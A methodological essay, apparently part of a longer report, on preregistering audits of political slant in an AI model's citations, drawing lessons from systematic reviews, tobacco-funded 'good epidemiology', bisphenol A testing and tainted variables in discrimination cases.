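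Kirkham, Altman and Williamson (2010), in *Bias Due to Changes in Specified Outcomes during the Systematic Review Process*, compared 288 new Cochrane reviews with their protocols. At least one outcome differed in 64 of them (22 per cent). *Preferred reporting items for systematic review and meta-analysis protocols (PRISMA-P) 2015 statement*, a guide to writing protocols, reports that only four of the 64 gave a reason. Outcomes that reviewers had added or promoted were more likely to be statistically significant than outcomes they had left unchanged.

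So departures seem to favour positive results. Reviewers may have promoted some outcomes because more trials had measured them, which would also make statistically significant results more likely. But readers can't tell this from favouritism if the review doesn't explain the change.

Those figures are about outcomes, but an auditor would be more tempted to change the rules for inclusion and quality. *Adherence to Protocol Registration Among Systematic Reviews on Photobiomodulation* (2026) counts these changes too. It covers 129 registered reviews of a form of light therapy, 29 of which departed from their protocols. Fourteen searched extra databases, two changed the tool they used to rate risk of bias, and one changed which patients were eligible. The paper classes six reviews as having made major changes.

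Only 2 of 129 reviews changed their rating tool, which suggests that reviewers who commit to a quality standard usually keep to it. But the result comes from a single field, and most of those reviewers probably had less reason to switch than a developer accused of bias. The study also classes a new rating tool as a minor change. In an audit of citations it could be the most important change, since Jüni and colleagues got opposite results from the same 17 heparin trials by switching quality scales.

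Guidance for reviewers allows some changes to a review's protocol. *The PRISMA Statement for Reporting Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses* (2009) accepts that reviewers may broaden an eligibility rule that proves too narrow. *COSMOS-E* (2019) says they may adapt a protocol to the number and type of studies available, but not to the studies' results. An auditor could likewise adjust a criterion after learning how many documents have a named author, but without learning which side those documents take.

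Recent studies also show that a registration number can guarantee little. *Methodological Rigor and Integrity of Systematic Reviews and Meta‐Analyses From Nursing‐Affiliated Institutions* (2026) covers 38 reviews from North Africa. Half were described as registered, but only three of those had updated records, two had incorrect numbers, and one used someone else's registration. The sample is small, but anyone who checked the numbers would have noticed the problem.

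Some failures are hard to detect unless the researchers disclose them. *Complement-amplified thrombotic microangiopathy in systemic lupus erythematosus and lupus nephritis* (2026) was registered with a start date of 29 May, but its search results had been exported on 17 March. The registration also said that two people would select and appraise the studies, but only one did. The researchers disclosed this. If they hadn't, the review would have looked prospective in the register.

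Registration does not ensure publication, either. *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review* (2025) found that only half of the registered protocols for reviews of animal studies led to a publication. Many of the others may have gone unpublished for lack of time or money. But a register lets outsiders count the unpublished reviews, which would be useful if a developer commissioned several audits and released only one.

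### The critics' case

The main critics of preregistration doubt that a dated plan has much to do with good research. Szollosi and colleagues (2020) argue that a strong theory already dictates which comparisons to make, and that registering a weak theory does nothing to improve it. Nor does registration improve a poor measure, since a researcher can preregister a useless questionnaire and follow the plan exactly. Devezer and colleagues (2021) warn that registration can make poor work look rigorous, and they deny that using the same data twice is wrong in itself. Rubin (2022) argues that readers can spot weak reasoning in a paper even if its authors mislead them about when they came up with that reasoning.

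Rubin's argument is somewhat persuasive for quality criteria. Whether peer review is a good test of a factual claim doesn't depend on whether anyone knows which side has more peer-reviewed papers, so a reader can assess the developer's reasons for using it without knowing when it was chosen. But the reader sees only the criterion the developer chose to defend, and others may have been equally justified.

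Szollosi and colleagues' argument is weaker for an audit of sources than for science, because no theory of source quality comes close to giving a single rule for judging documents on whether governments should restrict meat consumption. Even in science, few theories settle every decision about which cases to exclude and which model to fit.

Defenders also say that a plan is meant to let readers see how easily a claim could have failed, and that critics have mistaken this purpose. On this view, readers must still judge whether the theory and the measures are good. In 1866 John Venn described a man who fired at a barn door and then chalked a target around the bullet hole. The man might have been an excellent shot, but a hole in a target drawn afterwards was no evidence of it.

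The critics are right that people can treat registration as a mark of credibility in itself. Registration alone had no visible benefit in economics, yet Brodeur and colleagues believe many readers give it substantial weight. The critics are also right that an analysis devised later can be better than the planned one. Suppose a researcher who didn't plan for extreme values gets an insignificant result, then notices several measurements that look like errors. Removing them may make the analysis more accurate, but it also gives the researcher a second chance at a false positive. The researcher can keep the better analysis and warn readers about this risk by reporting both results and identifying the one that came later.

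Some critics also fear that preregistration discourages researchers from exploring their data. Collins and colleagues (2021) tested this and found that people who had completed a preregistration task did not explore less overall, but were less likely to run one of the seven analyses, which contained a surprising result. This difference may be due to chance, because participants could not have known in advance which analysis was interesting.

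### What transfers to an audit of cited sources

The evidence from economics suggests that merely announcing an audit would do little good. The benefits of preregistration, if they are real, come from plans that leave few decisions for later. A plan to compare "reliable sources" is no more specific than the economists' plans to measure "health outcomes".

An auditor who files the criterion before asking the assistant any of the questions has one advantage over a systematic reviewer, because the citations do not exist yet. The studies in a review usually exist before the protocol does, and the reviewer may have read many of them. Some methodologists refuse to call a plan a preregistration unless its authors can show that they had no access to the data when they wrote it. Brodeur and colleagues wrote their own plan after collecting the test statistics, so they describe their whole study as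 exploratory. The auditor's advantage is limited to the citations, since the documents in the baseline are already on the web.

It would be harder to tell whether preregistration was working from a collection of audits than from a collection of research studies. Most researchers want a significant result, so flexibility in their analyses produces a visible surplus of results just past the significance cutoff. Developers want to find no slant, while their critics want to find one. If both bent their criteria, the distortions could partly cancel out across many audits, and the overall pattern might look normal even though every audit was wrong. The only reliable check would be to compare each audit with its plan, as Goldacre and colleagues did for clinical trials, which took them between one and seven hours per trial.

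Registered reports could prevent unwelcome results from going unpublished. Before anyone counted the citations, a journal or another outside body could review the criteria and promise to publish the audit whatever it found. This would stop a developer from burying a finding of slant or a critic from dropping an audit that found none. The promise would be most valuable if the publisher had no stake in the results. The medical journals' treatment of the correction letters suggests that someone other than the publisher should check whether the audit followed its plan.

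## What would have to be fixed before an audit of cited sources?

An auditor who registers only a plan to "compare the assistant's citations with sources of similar quality" leaves at least nine decisions open. In the hundred-document example, seven of them can each move the measured slant by 15 points or more, and the other two can change the verdict. The figures below are invented, and each shows the effect of changing a single decision. Unless stated otherwise, they assume that all 20 cited documents pass the quality rule.

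### The questions and the baseline

An assistant may lean left on one topic and right on another, as The Economist found in Google's results for "Trump" and "crime". If it leans 25 points one way on ten questions and 25 points the other way on ten more, an auditor can report a 25-point lean in either direction, or no lean, by choosing which questions to keep. Wording matters too, because "Should governments restrict meat consumption?" may bring up different pages from "Should governments tell people what to eat?" The plan needs the exact wording of each question and a rule for selecting the questions, such as a random draw from a list someone else published. It should also specify whether opposite leans cancel out, because an average of zero over those 20 questions would be accurate but would hide the slant on each one.

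For the baseline, the auditor has to choose a search engine, a query, a location, a number of results and a date. Grossman and colleagues found little overlap between Google and Bing, so the choice of engine alone could shift the balance. The date could shift it too. In the week after a United Nations report urges people to eat less meat, the number of the 100 documents that support restriction might rise from 50 to 65, which would reduce the raw slant from 25 points to 10. Duplicates have a smaller effect. If ten of side B's documents are copies of one syndicated article, counting it once leaves side B with 41 documents and reduces the slant from 25 points to 20. Web pages also change, so the auditor should save a copy of each one on the day of the search.

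### Ratings and stance labels

An auditor can rate the whole site, the article or each claim in it. Site ratings take little work and leave little room for judgement, but they give an unsourced opinion column the same score as the investigation published beside it. Suppose side B's case appears mainly in the opinion pages of respected newspapers. Rating by site might pass 40 documents from each side and leave a slant of 25 points, while rating by article might pass 40 from side A but only 20 from side B and leave a slant of 8 points. Checking each claim is the most exact method, but the auditor then has to decide which claims to check and how many errors a document can contain and still pass.

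The plan also has to define what counts as one citation. If the assistant links to one of side B's documents six times, counting links instead of documents lowers the raw slant from 25 points to 10.

The quality criterion needs a precise definition before the audit, since the choice of criterion moved the result from 0 to 35 points in the earlier table. If the criterion is "peer-reviewed", the definition should state whether it includes preprints or newspaper reports about peer-reviewed studies. If the criterion is a score, its weights and cut-off must be fixed too. Suppose a document earns one point each for a named author, a list of sources and first-hand data. A cut-off of two points might pass 30 documents from each side, while a cut-off of three might pass 21 from side A and 9 from side B. The slant would then be 25 points with the lower cut-off and 5 with the higher one. A short manual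 with worked examples, including difficult cases, would leave fewer decisions to individual raters.

Documents without a rating can matter as much as the cut-off. Suppose an outside organisation has not rated 40 of the 100 documents. Ten of these come from side A and 30 from side B, because side B relies more on small local groups. Among the rated documents, 24 from side A and 12 from side B pass. If the auditor drops the unrated documents, the slant is 8 points. If the auditor counts them as passing, it is 30.

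Stance labels look more objective than quality ratings, but they can do just as much. Suppose 12 of side A's baseline documents, and 6 of the 15 that the assistant cited, propose a tax on meat but oppose any legal limit. The raw slant depends on how the auditor labels them:

| Label for the tax documents | Side A's share of citations | Side A's share of baseline | Raw slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side A | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
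| Neither side | 64% | 43% | 21 points |
| Side B | 45% | 38% | 7 points |

An audit plan needs written definitions of both source categories, a rule for documents that fit neither, and the names or qualifications of the people who assign the labels. If a language model assigns them, the plan should record the model's version and instructions, and how often its labels must match those of human readers before the auditor will rely on them.

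### The calculation, the threshold and the runs

Changing the weights of the quality bands moved an earlier result from 8 points to 25, so the plan has to specify the weights. It also has to fix the number of bands, because with many narrow bands the assistant may cite a document from a band that contains no baseline documents, which leaves nothing to compare the citation with. The auditor could drop that citation or merge the band with its neighbour, and these choices can give different results.

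No size of slant automatically counts as bias, so the plan has to set a threshold. Otherwise, a developer can call 14 points trivial and a critic can call 6 points damning. The plan also has to allow for chance, because an even-handed assistant that drew 20 documents at random from the 100 would show a slant of 10 points or more, in one direction or the other, about 45 per cent of the time.

Repeated runs give a dishonest auditor more chances to find a slant. That same assistant would show a slant of at least 10 points towards side A in 23 per cent of runs. An auditor who ran the test five times and kept the worst result would find such a slant 72 per cent of the time, if the runs were independent. A developer could also test several versions of its model and publish the best result. The plan should fix the model version, the number of runs, the account and the settings, as well as what happens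 if the assistant refuses to answer or the developer updates the model halfway through.

Evaluators often fail to report such details even afterwards. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 50,000 combinations of model, test and metric in public reports. In 94 per cent of them, it found no temperature reported, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary from run to run.

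### A sample registration

The following plan would cover the question about meat and 29 others. Its choices are illustrations, and another auditor could defend different ones.

| Item | Registered choice |
|---|---|
| Questions | The 30 questions in sealed file 1, including "Should governments restrict meat consumption to slow global warming?" Sealed file 2 holds 30 more in reserve. |
| Assistant | One named model version, with web search on, default settings and a new account. Ten runs per question, all on one date. A refusal counts as a run without citations. |
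| Baseline | The first 100 distinct documents that take a side, from a Google search for the same words on the same date and from the same city. Copies of an article count once. |
| Unit | The article. It counts once, however many runs or links cite it. |
| Stance | Two people label each document A, B or neither from a written definition, and a third settles disagreements. Side A is the position that left-wing voters favour in a named survey. Documents labelled "neither" drop out. |
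| Pass rule | A document passes if it names the person who wrote it, gives a source for each main factual claim, and contradicts none of the official figures on an attached list. Otherwise it fails. |
| Missing pages | The auditor pays for access where necessary. Pages that have vanished drop out of both sets, and the audit lists them. |
| Adjustment | Two bands, pass and fail, weighted by the citations in each. If one band has no baseline documents, the auditor merges the two for that question. |
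| Verdict | The auditor averages the 30 adjusted slants and calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval. The assistant is "slanted" if the whole interval lies more than 10 points from zero, "not materially slanted" if the whole interval lies within 10 points of zero, and "unresolved" otherwise. |

The survey in the stance row provides a consistent way to decide which side to call A across all 30 questions. Without it, the auditor could choose separately for each question and make the slants add up or cancel out.

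The threshold determines how many questions the audit needs. With the meat question alone, the margin of error would be about 20 points either way. An adjusted slant of 25 points would have an interval from 5 to 45 and count as unresolved. No result could clear the assistant, because an interval 40 points wide cannot fit between −10 and 10.

With 30 questions, the margin shrinks to about 7 points if the measured slant varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 18 points. The auditor could then clear the assistant if its average slant were below about 3 points, and count the result against it if the average were above about 17. Halving the margin again would take about 120 questions. The auditor can do this arithmetic before collecting any data, and may find that the planned audit is too small to support either conclusion.

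### Hiding the stance from the raters

People who know what a document concludes may let the conclusion affect how they rate its quality, as participants did in the 1979 death penalty experiment. If they know which documents the assistant cited, they may also rate those too generously or too harshly. One team should therefore label stance, and another should rate quality from a single shuffled list of cited and uncited documents.

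Someone who reads a whole article will usually learn which side it takes. But the quality team can check for an author and a list of sources in a copy with the headline and conclusions blacked out. Someone else can extract the factual claims and present them one at a time for the accuracy check. Some clues will remain, since a claim about methane from cattle hints at the author's view. The auditor can test how well the blinding works by asking raters to guess each document's stance. With 50 documents on each side, guesswork gets 60 or more of the 100 right less than 3 per cent of the time, so a score of 80 would mean that the blinding had failed.

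The auditor who does the calculation can also work blind. Physicists sometimes hide the true result from themselves until they have settled their method, a practice called blind analysis. In an audit, a colleague could randomly shuffle the stance labels among the documents so that the auditor can test the software and fix its errors without seeing the real slant. When the software works, the colleague restores the real labels and the auditor runs the calculation once.

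### Pilot questions and sealed questions

Nobody can write a good pass rule without trying it on real documents. *PREP-Eval*, a plan for AI evaluations by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, includes pilot tests for this reason and asks evaluators to document every resulting change. In a source audit, the auditor could tune the rule on a few pilot questions, then apply it to questions that stay sealed until the rule is final. The stance labels should also stay hidden during the pilot. Otherwise, an auditor who learns that a rule favours side A on the pilot questions may reasonably expect the same on the sealed ones.

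Sealing also stops the developer from preparing the assistant for the test. In *AI Evaluation Authorities*, Chadda, McGregor and colleagues (2024) built a system for this purpose. A trusted organisation keeps the test data, runs the developer's model on it, and releases only the overall findings. Their example tests software that recognises names in text. They quote a textbook's advice to lock test data away, and to get a completely new set if you dislike the results and want to try again. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a similar new programme, which tests models on data they have not been exposed to, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

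Commercial assistants, however, run on their developers' own computers, so the developer receives each sealed question as soon as the auditor asks it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's questions and the model's answers without consent. Without such a promise, a set of questions can be used for only one audit.

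Permanent secrecy is also a problem because critics who see only an overall score can't check how the auditor rated each document. An auditor who plans to use the questions only once can avoid this by publishing everything afterwards.

### What a dated hash proves

A sealed file raises an obvious suspicion, which is that the auditor might swap it for another. A cryptographic hash can prevent this. The auditor runs the file through a standard function such as SHA-256, which turns it into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. If the auditor publishes the string now and the file later, anyone can check that they match. (The file should include a long random number. Otherwise, a developer could hash likely lists of questions until one matched.)

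A funding pitch on Manifund, a website where donors back projects, describes PRML, a tool for AI evaluations. PRML puts nine items from an evaluation plan into a file, hashes the file, and has an independent authority timestamp the hash. Its developer claims only that this proves the standard came before the result, not that the result is correct.

Even that claim has limits, because the timestamp shows only that one document existed by a certain date, not whether others did. The developer with five defensible criteria could file five plans, one for each, and later reveal whichever plan cleared the assistant. All five hashes would be genuine, but the evidence would be as weak as if the developer had registered nothing. A public register that lists every plan filed for an audit would expose this. So would an agreement that only one hash counts and that the developer must send it to its critic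 before the audit starts.

The timestamp also doesn't show that the test came after registration. An auditor could question the assistant in private, choose a criterion, register it, and then pretend to begin. PRML's developer calls the missing link between the plan and the test run the tool's main technical gap. Carro and colleagues suggest having outsiders review the plan and ask for changes, since someone who had already finished the study would struggle to make them. Auditing a model version released after registration would also help, at least if the auditor is an outsider with no early access to it.

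The auditor needs to hash only the questions, because they must stay secret. The auditor can publish the rest of the plan, including the pass rule and the threshold.

### Changing the plan

Some registered rules will prove unworkable or wrong, and keeping them would produce a bad audit. Changing them quietly would defeat the purpose of registering them, so auditors should record every change in a public log and leave the original plan intact. Each entry should give the date, the change, the reason, who proposed it and what that person had already seen. A change is fairly harmless if that person had seen only the documents. Readers should be more suspicious if the person had also seen the stance labels, and more so if they had seen the slant.

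Carro and colleagues likewise want the original plan kept on record and every departure from it explained in the final report. But their protocol also includes a step in which evaluators explore the data and adjust the analysis plan before running the planned analysis. In an audit of slant, that step could let the auditor revise the criterion after seeing the result, so the exploration should use shuffled stance labels.

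PRML's developer kept such a log for the project itself. The pitch's original deadline for another organisation's software to adopt the tool was 1 December 2026. The developer later moved it to February 2027 and added other ways to succeed, such as one paid contract. Both changes make the test easier to pass. The developer discloses them in the pitch and attributes the delay to the timing of funding decisions, so donors can judge whether that justifies it.

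The sample registration contains a mistake that both parties could recognize without knowing the slant, which shows how an amendment could work. Its pass rule requires a document to name the person who wrote it, but government agencies often publish reports under the agency's name alone. The rule therefore fails reports that supply the official figures used to check other documents' accuracy.

Suppose that under the registered rule, 18 baseline documents from side A and 12 from side B pass. The assistant cited 14 documents that pass, 10 of them from side A, and 6 that fail, 5 of them from side A. Side A makes up 60 per cent of the baseline documents that pass and 46 per cent of those that fail, so its expected share is

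0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 46 = 56 per cent.

The adjusted slant is 75 − 56, or 19 points.

The amended rule accepts an organisation as the author. Fourteen official reports now pass, 12 from side A and 2 from side B, bringing the totals to 30 for side A and 14 for side B. The 6 cited documents that had failed were all official reports, so every cited document now passes. Side A's expected share rises to 68 per cent and the slant drops to 7 points.

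If the other 29 questions followed the same pattern, the amended rule would change the verdict. With a margin of 7 points, the interval under the registered rule would run from 12 to 26, and the assistant would count as slanted. Under the amended rule, the interval would run from 0 to 14, and the verdict would be unresolved.

The auditor's next step depends on who noticed the mistake and when. If the quality raters spotted it while the stances and citations were still hidden, the auditor should report the amended result as the main one, with the registered result beside it. If the developer pointed it out after seeing the finding of slant, the correction is just as valid, but the developer had reason to look only for mistakes that hurt its case. The auditor should then report 19 points as the registered result and 7 as the corrected one, and treat neither as final. The 30 reserve questions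 can settle the matter, because the amended rule will be in place before anyone sees how their documents divide.

This treatment suits clear errors. A developer who says after the result that peer review would have been a better criterion is proposing a different standard, not identifying a mistake in the plan. The auditor can report the result under that standard as an extra analysis, but the verdict doesn't change.

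### How far AI evaluators have adopted preregistration

Several groups now recommend registering AI evaluations in advance, but there is little public evidence that evaluators do it. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should apply predefined criteria, and that registering the questions, metrics and criteria for success before the results are known can protect an audit from bias. They also want auditors to be free to widen an inquiry when new problems emerge. An auditor can do both by reporting the additional findings separately from the registered ones. Their paper is about safety and security, so an auditor of citations would be using its methods for a different purpose.

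NIST released draft guidance on automated tests of language models in January 2026. The accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, calls the practices preliminary and their adoption voluntary. According to the PRML pitch, the draft compares writing down criteria in advance to preregistration in science. The comparison favours the pitch's own product, but even if it is accurate, voluntary guidance doesn't require anyone to register anything. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network, does not cover how to interpret results, so it is unlikely to help an auditor decide how large a slant counts as bias.

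PREP-Eval gives the most detailed instructions. It divides an evaluation into six phases. Evaluators register at the end of the third, after setting their goals, choosing their methods and writing a project plan. At the end of the sixth, they file a final report beside the original plan. Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol by applying it retrospectively to five existing studies and to one hypothetical case. These cases show that the form can fit different kinds of evaluation, but not that it changes what evaluators conclude. Evaluators can also register privately, which may improve their planning but won't persuade outsiders.

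Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Audit Cards* that auditors publish a standard summary after an audit, stating who conducted it, what they tested and how, what access they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. The researchers scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems from 0 to 2 for how fully the reports covered such matters. The average was 0.86, and the average for the selection and payment of auditors was only 0.15. A completed card would help readers spot a conflict of interest, but an auditor could fill it in honestly after choosing a criterion to suit the result.

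In Reuel and colleagues' reporting system, the field for a preregistration link is empty for all 635 benchmarks. This is weak evidence that nobody preregisters, because the system collects most of its information automatically from sources that may not record such links. The field for whether a benchmark is still maintained is also empty for all of them.

PRML's developer also read 29 published case studies from a Singapore government programme for testing AI products. The programme asks participants to publish their pass thresholds, but by the developer's count, a reader could work out the rule for passing in only three of the case studies, and only one gave an explicit number. The developer made the count alone and is raising money to fix this problem, so someone else should repeat the count.

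Some evaluators plan in advance but leave no public record of it. According to Carro and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute said in 2024 that it uses preregistration. One assurance firm told PRML's developer that the firm's own assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. The developer calls this the strongest objection to the project so far. Such a plan may be enough for a client who trusts the firm, but a critic who suspects that an AI developer and its auditor chose the standard together would still need to see the plan and its date.

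## Can a criterion fixed in advance still be slanted?

A dated plan shows when an auditor chose a criterion, but not what the auditor already knew about it. Rating organisations publish their scores for well-known outlets, so an auditor can work out which side a criterion will favour before registering it. On Lin and colleagues' combined scale, for example, a pass mark of 0.55 includes MSNBC and excludes Fox News.

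Public ratings make pre-specification easier to evade, because a developer can privately compare the available criteria and register the most convenient one. One objection to pre-specification was that these same ratings make it unnecessary.

A developer who can only roughly forecast the results can still choose a slanted criterion in advance. In the earlier model, picking the lowest of 20 independent results moved the slant by about 11 points. If the developer instead has forecasts that correlate at 0.7 with the real results, picking the lowest forecast moves the slant by 0.7 × 11, or about 8 points. The developer would then report about 2 points on average instead of the true 10, and the criterion's timestamp would still be genuine.

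### Registering an analysis of familiar data

Researchers who reuse old surveys and health records have the same problem, because the data exist before the plan does. *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* (Baldwin, Pingault and colleagues, 2022) concludes that preregistration cannot fully protect against bias once researchers have had access to the data. At worst, a researcher runs several analyses and registers only those with notable results. Even reading other people's papers on a dataset can influence the choice of analysis. The paper also cites a check of 323 clinical trials published in 2008, 45 of which were registered only after they finished.

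Their simplest remedy is for researchers to disclose their earlier work with the data, ideally with an access log from whoever holds the data. For example, *The influence of minority stress-related experiences on mental wellbeing*, a registered report on adolescents, declares its authors' earlier analyses of the same survey, including one that had already suggested differences in wellbeing between the groups they planned to compare.

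An auditor or developer could declare every trial search they ran and every list of ratings they consulted. They could also register a forecast of how many documents from each side will pass. If they forecast 30 from side A and 10 from side B, and the count is 31 and 9, readers will know that whoever chose the criterion could predict its effect. Someone could lie about this, so when anyone can look up the ratings, readers would do better to assume that whoever chose the criterion knew them than to rely on a denial.

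A stronger remedy is to restrict access to the data. *Reducing bias in secondary data analysis* proposes that the organisation holding a dataset release only part of it at first. The researcher uses that part to write an analysis script, and receives the rest only after registering the script. In an audit of web sources, nobody can withhold the data because anyone can search the web, so the closest equivalent is to keep the questions sealed.

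Splitting the data also protects against only one kind of foreknowledge. If a criterion favoured side A on the pilot questions by luck, that advantage will not carry over to the sealed ones. But if a rating generally scores conservative outlets lower, it will do so on the sealed questions too, and a developer who knows this can predict the slant without seeing those questions.

The effect of a rule is harder to predict when someone has to read the document to apply it. A developer can look up an outlet's score in a few seconds. But nobody publishes a list of which articles give a source for each factual claim, so the developer would have to rate a large sample to find out which side such a rule favours.

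### "Good epidemiology" and second-hand smoke

An interested party can promote a standard before the evidence arrives, as the tobacco industry did in its campaign over second-hand smoke. Ong and Glantz (2001) reconstructed the campaign from internal industry documents in *Constructing "sound science" and "good epidemiology"*. In the 1990s Philip Morris promoted a set of rules called "Good Epidemiology Practices", which it had adapted from a proposal by the Chemical Manufacturers Association. The company had connections to seemingly independent seminars on the rules in the United States, Britain, the European Union and China between 1994 and 2000, according to *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy to undermine unwelcome research* (2001), a press release from UCSF, Ong and Glantz's university.

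According to *The Science for Profit Model*, one of the rules the industry proposed was that regulators should reject evidence unless it showed a relative risk above 2, meaning that exposed people had more than twice the risk of everyone else. The relative risk from second-hand smoke is about 1.2 for lung cancer and 1.3 for heart disease.

The rule had most of the features of a fair criterion. It was precise, applied to any study of any substance, and came before the International Agency for Research on Cancer had finished its large European study of passive smoking and lung cancer. But earlier research had already shown roughly how large the risk was, so the company could set the threshold above it.

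A small relative risk can still matter a great deal. If a disease kills 10 in every 1,000 unexposed people, a relative risk of 1.2 means 2 more deaths per 1,000 exposed people, or 20,000 more if 10 million people are exposed. When the true relative risk is 1.2, the rule also rejects good studies more reliably than bad ones, because a small, noisy study may find a figure above 2 by chance, while a large, careful one almost never will.

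Caution about small risks is reasonable. People who live with smokers may also eat differently or have less money, and producing a relative risk of 1.2 takes a much weaker hidden difference than producing one of 2. This justifies asking for better controls or supporting evidence from other kinds of research, but not ignoring every result below a fixed threshold. UCSF reports Ong and Glantz's objection that a proper assessment considers all the evidence on a toxin, not just the epidemiology.

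The rest of "good epidemiology" is easier to defend, because professional bodies want much of it too. The German Society for Epidemiology has had its own guideline since 1999, *Guidelines and recommendations for ensuring Good Epidemiological Practice (GEP)*. Its eleven headings include study protocols, quality assurance and data storage, but not a minimum effect size. *Enhancing Credibility of Chemical Safety Studies* argues that epidemiologists should follow such guidelines and say so in their papers. A critic who rejected the whole package because of its sponsor would therefore have rejected sensible rules along with the one that suited the sponsor.

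Ong and Glantz could establish the company's motive because they had its documents. Critics of an AI developer will rarely have its internal emails, so they will usually have to judge a criterion by its effects.

### Good Laboratory Practice and bisphenol A

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) is a set of rules for how laboratories keep records, look after animals, calibrate equipment and store data. It helped one side in the dispute over bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in plastics and food-can linings, but nobody wrote it for that purpose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced it in 1978 after finding sloppy work at private testing companies. One of them, Industrial Bio-Test, had faked results, and three of its staff went to prison. The Environmental Protection Agency told 235 chemical companies to re-examine more than 4,000 tests that Industrial Bio-Test had run.

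Thirty years later, these rules against industry fraud worked in industry's favour. In *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* (2008), Myers, vom Saal and colleagues complained that the FDA and the European Food Safety Authority had declared BPA safe at current exposures mainly on the basis of a few industry-funded studies that followed GLP. The agencies had given little weight to hundreds of academic and government studies, many of which reported harm at low doses.

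Regulators require companies to follow GLP, but few university scientists follow it, so the filter sorted the studies largely by who had paid for them. In *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices*, vom Saal and Myers (2010) say that every industry-funded study found no effect at low doses, while more than 200 government-funded studies found one. If they are right, the filter also sorted the studies by result. *Biomonitoring Studies Should Be Used by Regulatory Agencies* blames such filters for expert panels reaching different conclusions from essentially the same literature.

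Myers and colleagues mainly argue that GLP doesn't test whether an experiment can detect harm. In two of the GLP studies, the researchers gave some animals a potent synthetic oestrogen to confirm that the experiment could detect a known effect, and it detected none. Myers and colleagues regard those experiments as failures. An equivalent rule for sources would check for a named author and a corrections policy without checking whether the article's claims are true.

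Tyl (2009), who had directed some of the criticised studies, defends the regulators' approach in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation*. She replies that vom Saal himself had recommended the dose of synthetic oestrogen in those two experiments, and that nobody had replicated the supposed effect of that dose. She argues that GLP studies for regulators follow official testing guidelines, which require enough animals to detect real effects, realistic doses and measures with a proven link to harm. Her mouse study had 28 animals of each sex per group in each generation, whereas a study that reported enlarged prostates had six or seven males per group. Some of the academic studies did not give BPA by mouth, even though the body inactivates more than 95 per cent of the BPA that people swallow.

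Becker, Janus and colleagues (2010), writing for industry associations in *Good Laboratory Practices*, say that regulators generally receive the raw data from GLP studies and can reach their own conclusions, which journal articles rarely allow. They deny wanting to exclude other studies in advance. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009), replying under the same title to an earlier letter from these associations, accept GLP's original purpose of preventing fraud. They object only to using GLP as proof that a study is valid.

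So the two camps agree on more than it seems. The problem was more the decision to use the standard as a filter than the standard itself. That decision came decades later, when anyone could see which studies would pass. An AI developer could likewise adopt a respected old rating system when it can already see which sources would pass. The age of the ratings wouldn't show why the developer chose them.

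The later history of BPA shows how much the choice of acceptable studies can change a result. In 2006 EFSA set a safe daily intake of 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, based on studies by Tyl's group. In 2023 it set a limit 250,000 times lower, based on a study of immune cells in mice. Germany's risk assessment institute chose different studies that year and arrived at a limit 1,000 times higher than EFSA's new one. EFSA's opinion, *Re-evaluation of the risks to public health*, comes with an assessment protocol and comments from a public consultation, but these did not settle the disagreement.

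In *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A*, Leist, Buettner and colleagues (2024) argued against the mouse study and proposed seven criteria for studies used to set a limit. The mouse study fails several of them. The criteria are therefore post hoc for that study, though they may serve well for later ones. Leist and colleagues also warned against using them as a checklist that excludes studies automatically.

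One of their criteria is independent confirmation. Myers and colleagues, on the opposite side, had demanded the same thing, and Tyl complained that larger studies had failed to replicate the low-dose findings. The standard is hard to dismiss as a trick because each side has used it against the other. An auditor could look for criteria that opposing sides have both used in this way.

### Tainted variables

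A rating can also hide a slant even if nobody chose it for that purpose. Lawyers and statisticians met this problem in American employment cases. Suppose a company pays men more than women on average, and replies that men hold more senior jobs. A comparison of men and women at the same rank finds no gap in pay. But if the company promoted men ahead of equally able women, rank is a product of the discrimination, and comparing people of equal rank removes the effect the court wants to measure. Rank is then a tainted variable, which means a control that the suspected bias has shaped.

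Controlling for a variable can mislead even if the employer's bias did not shape that variable. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) discusses Griggs v. Duke Power, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. The company required a high-school diploma for promotion, which drastically reduced how many black employees were eligible. The Court held that the diploma had little to do with doing the job well, and that the company's motive was irrelevant. An analyst who compared only employees with the same education would have found a smaller racial gap, or none, because that comparison leaves out the effect of the requirement. Jung and colleagues call this included-variable bias, following the legal scholar Ian Ayres.

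Leaving out a relevant control causes the opposite error. A fair bank that considers payment history can look biased to an analyst who has no data on it. In a dispute over citations, a critic risks this omitted-variable bias by reporting only the raw slant. A developer who adjusts for every available rating risks included-variable bias.

The diploma case applies almost directly to assistants whose search systems already use a quality rating. If a developer filters out every outlet below a certain score, and the auditor compares cited documents only with others above that score, the audit will probably find little or no slant. That result would show that the assistant follows the rating, but not that the rating is a good reason to leave a document out.

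A biased rating can hide a slant in an assistant's citations. As before, the baseline has 50 documents on each side, and the assistant cites 15 from side A and 5 from side B. Suppose 25 documents on each side are truly good, but the rating favours side A. All 20 cited documents pass.

| | Side A | Side B | Side A's expected share | Adjusted slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents that are truly good | 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 points |
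| Documents that pass the rating | 36 | 12 | 75% | 0 points |

The rating must have passed at least 11 weak documents from side A, because only 25 of the 36 it passed can be good. It must also have failed at least 13 good documents from side B. These errors raise side A's expected share to exactly the share the assistant gave it, so the audit no longer shows a slant.

Registering the rating a year in advance, enlarging the audit, or adding a second rating with the same errors would not change any of these figures.

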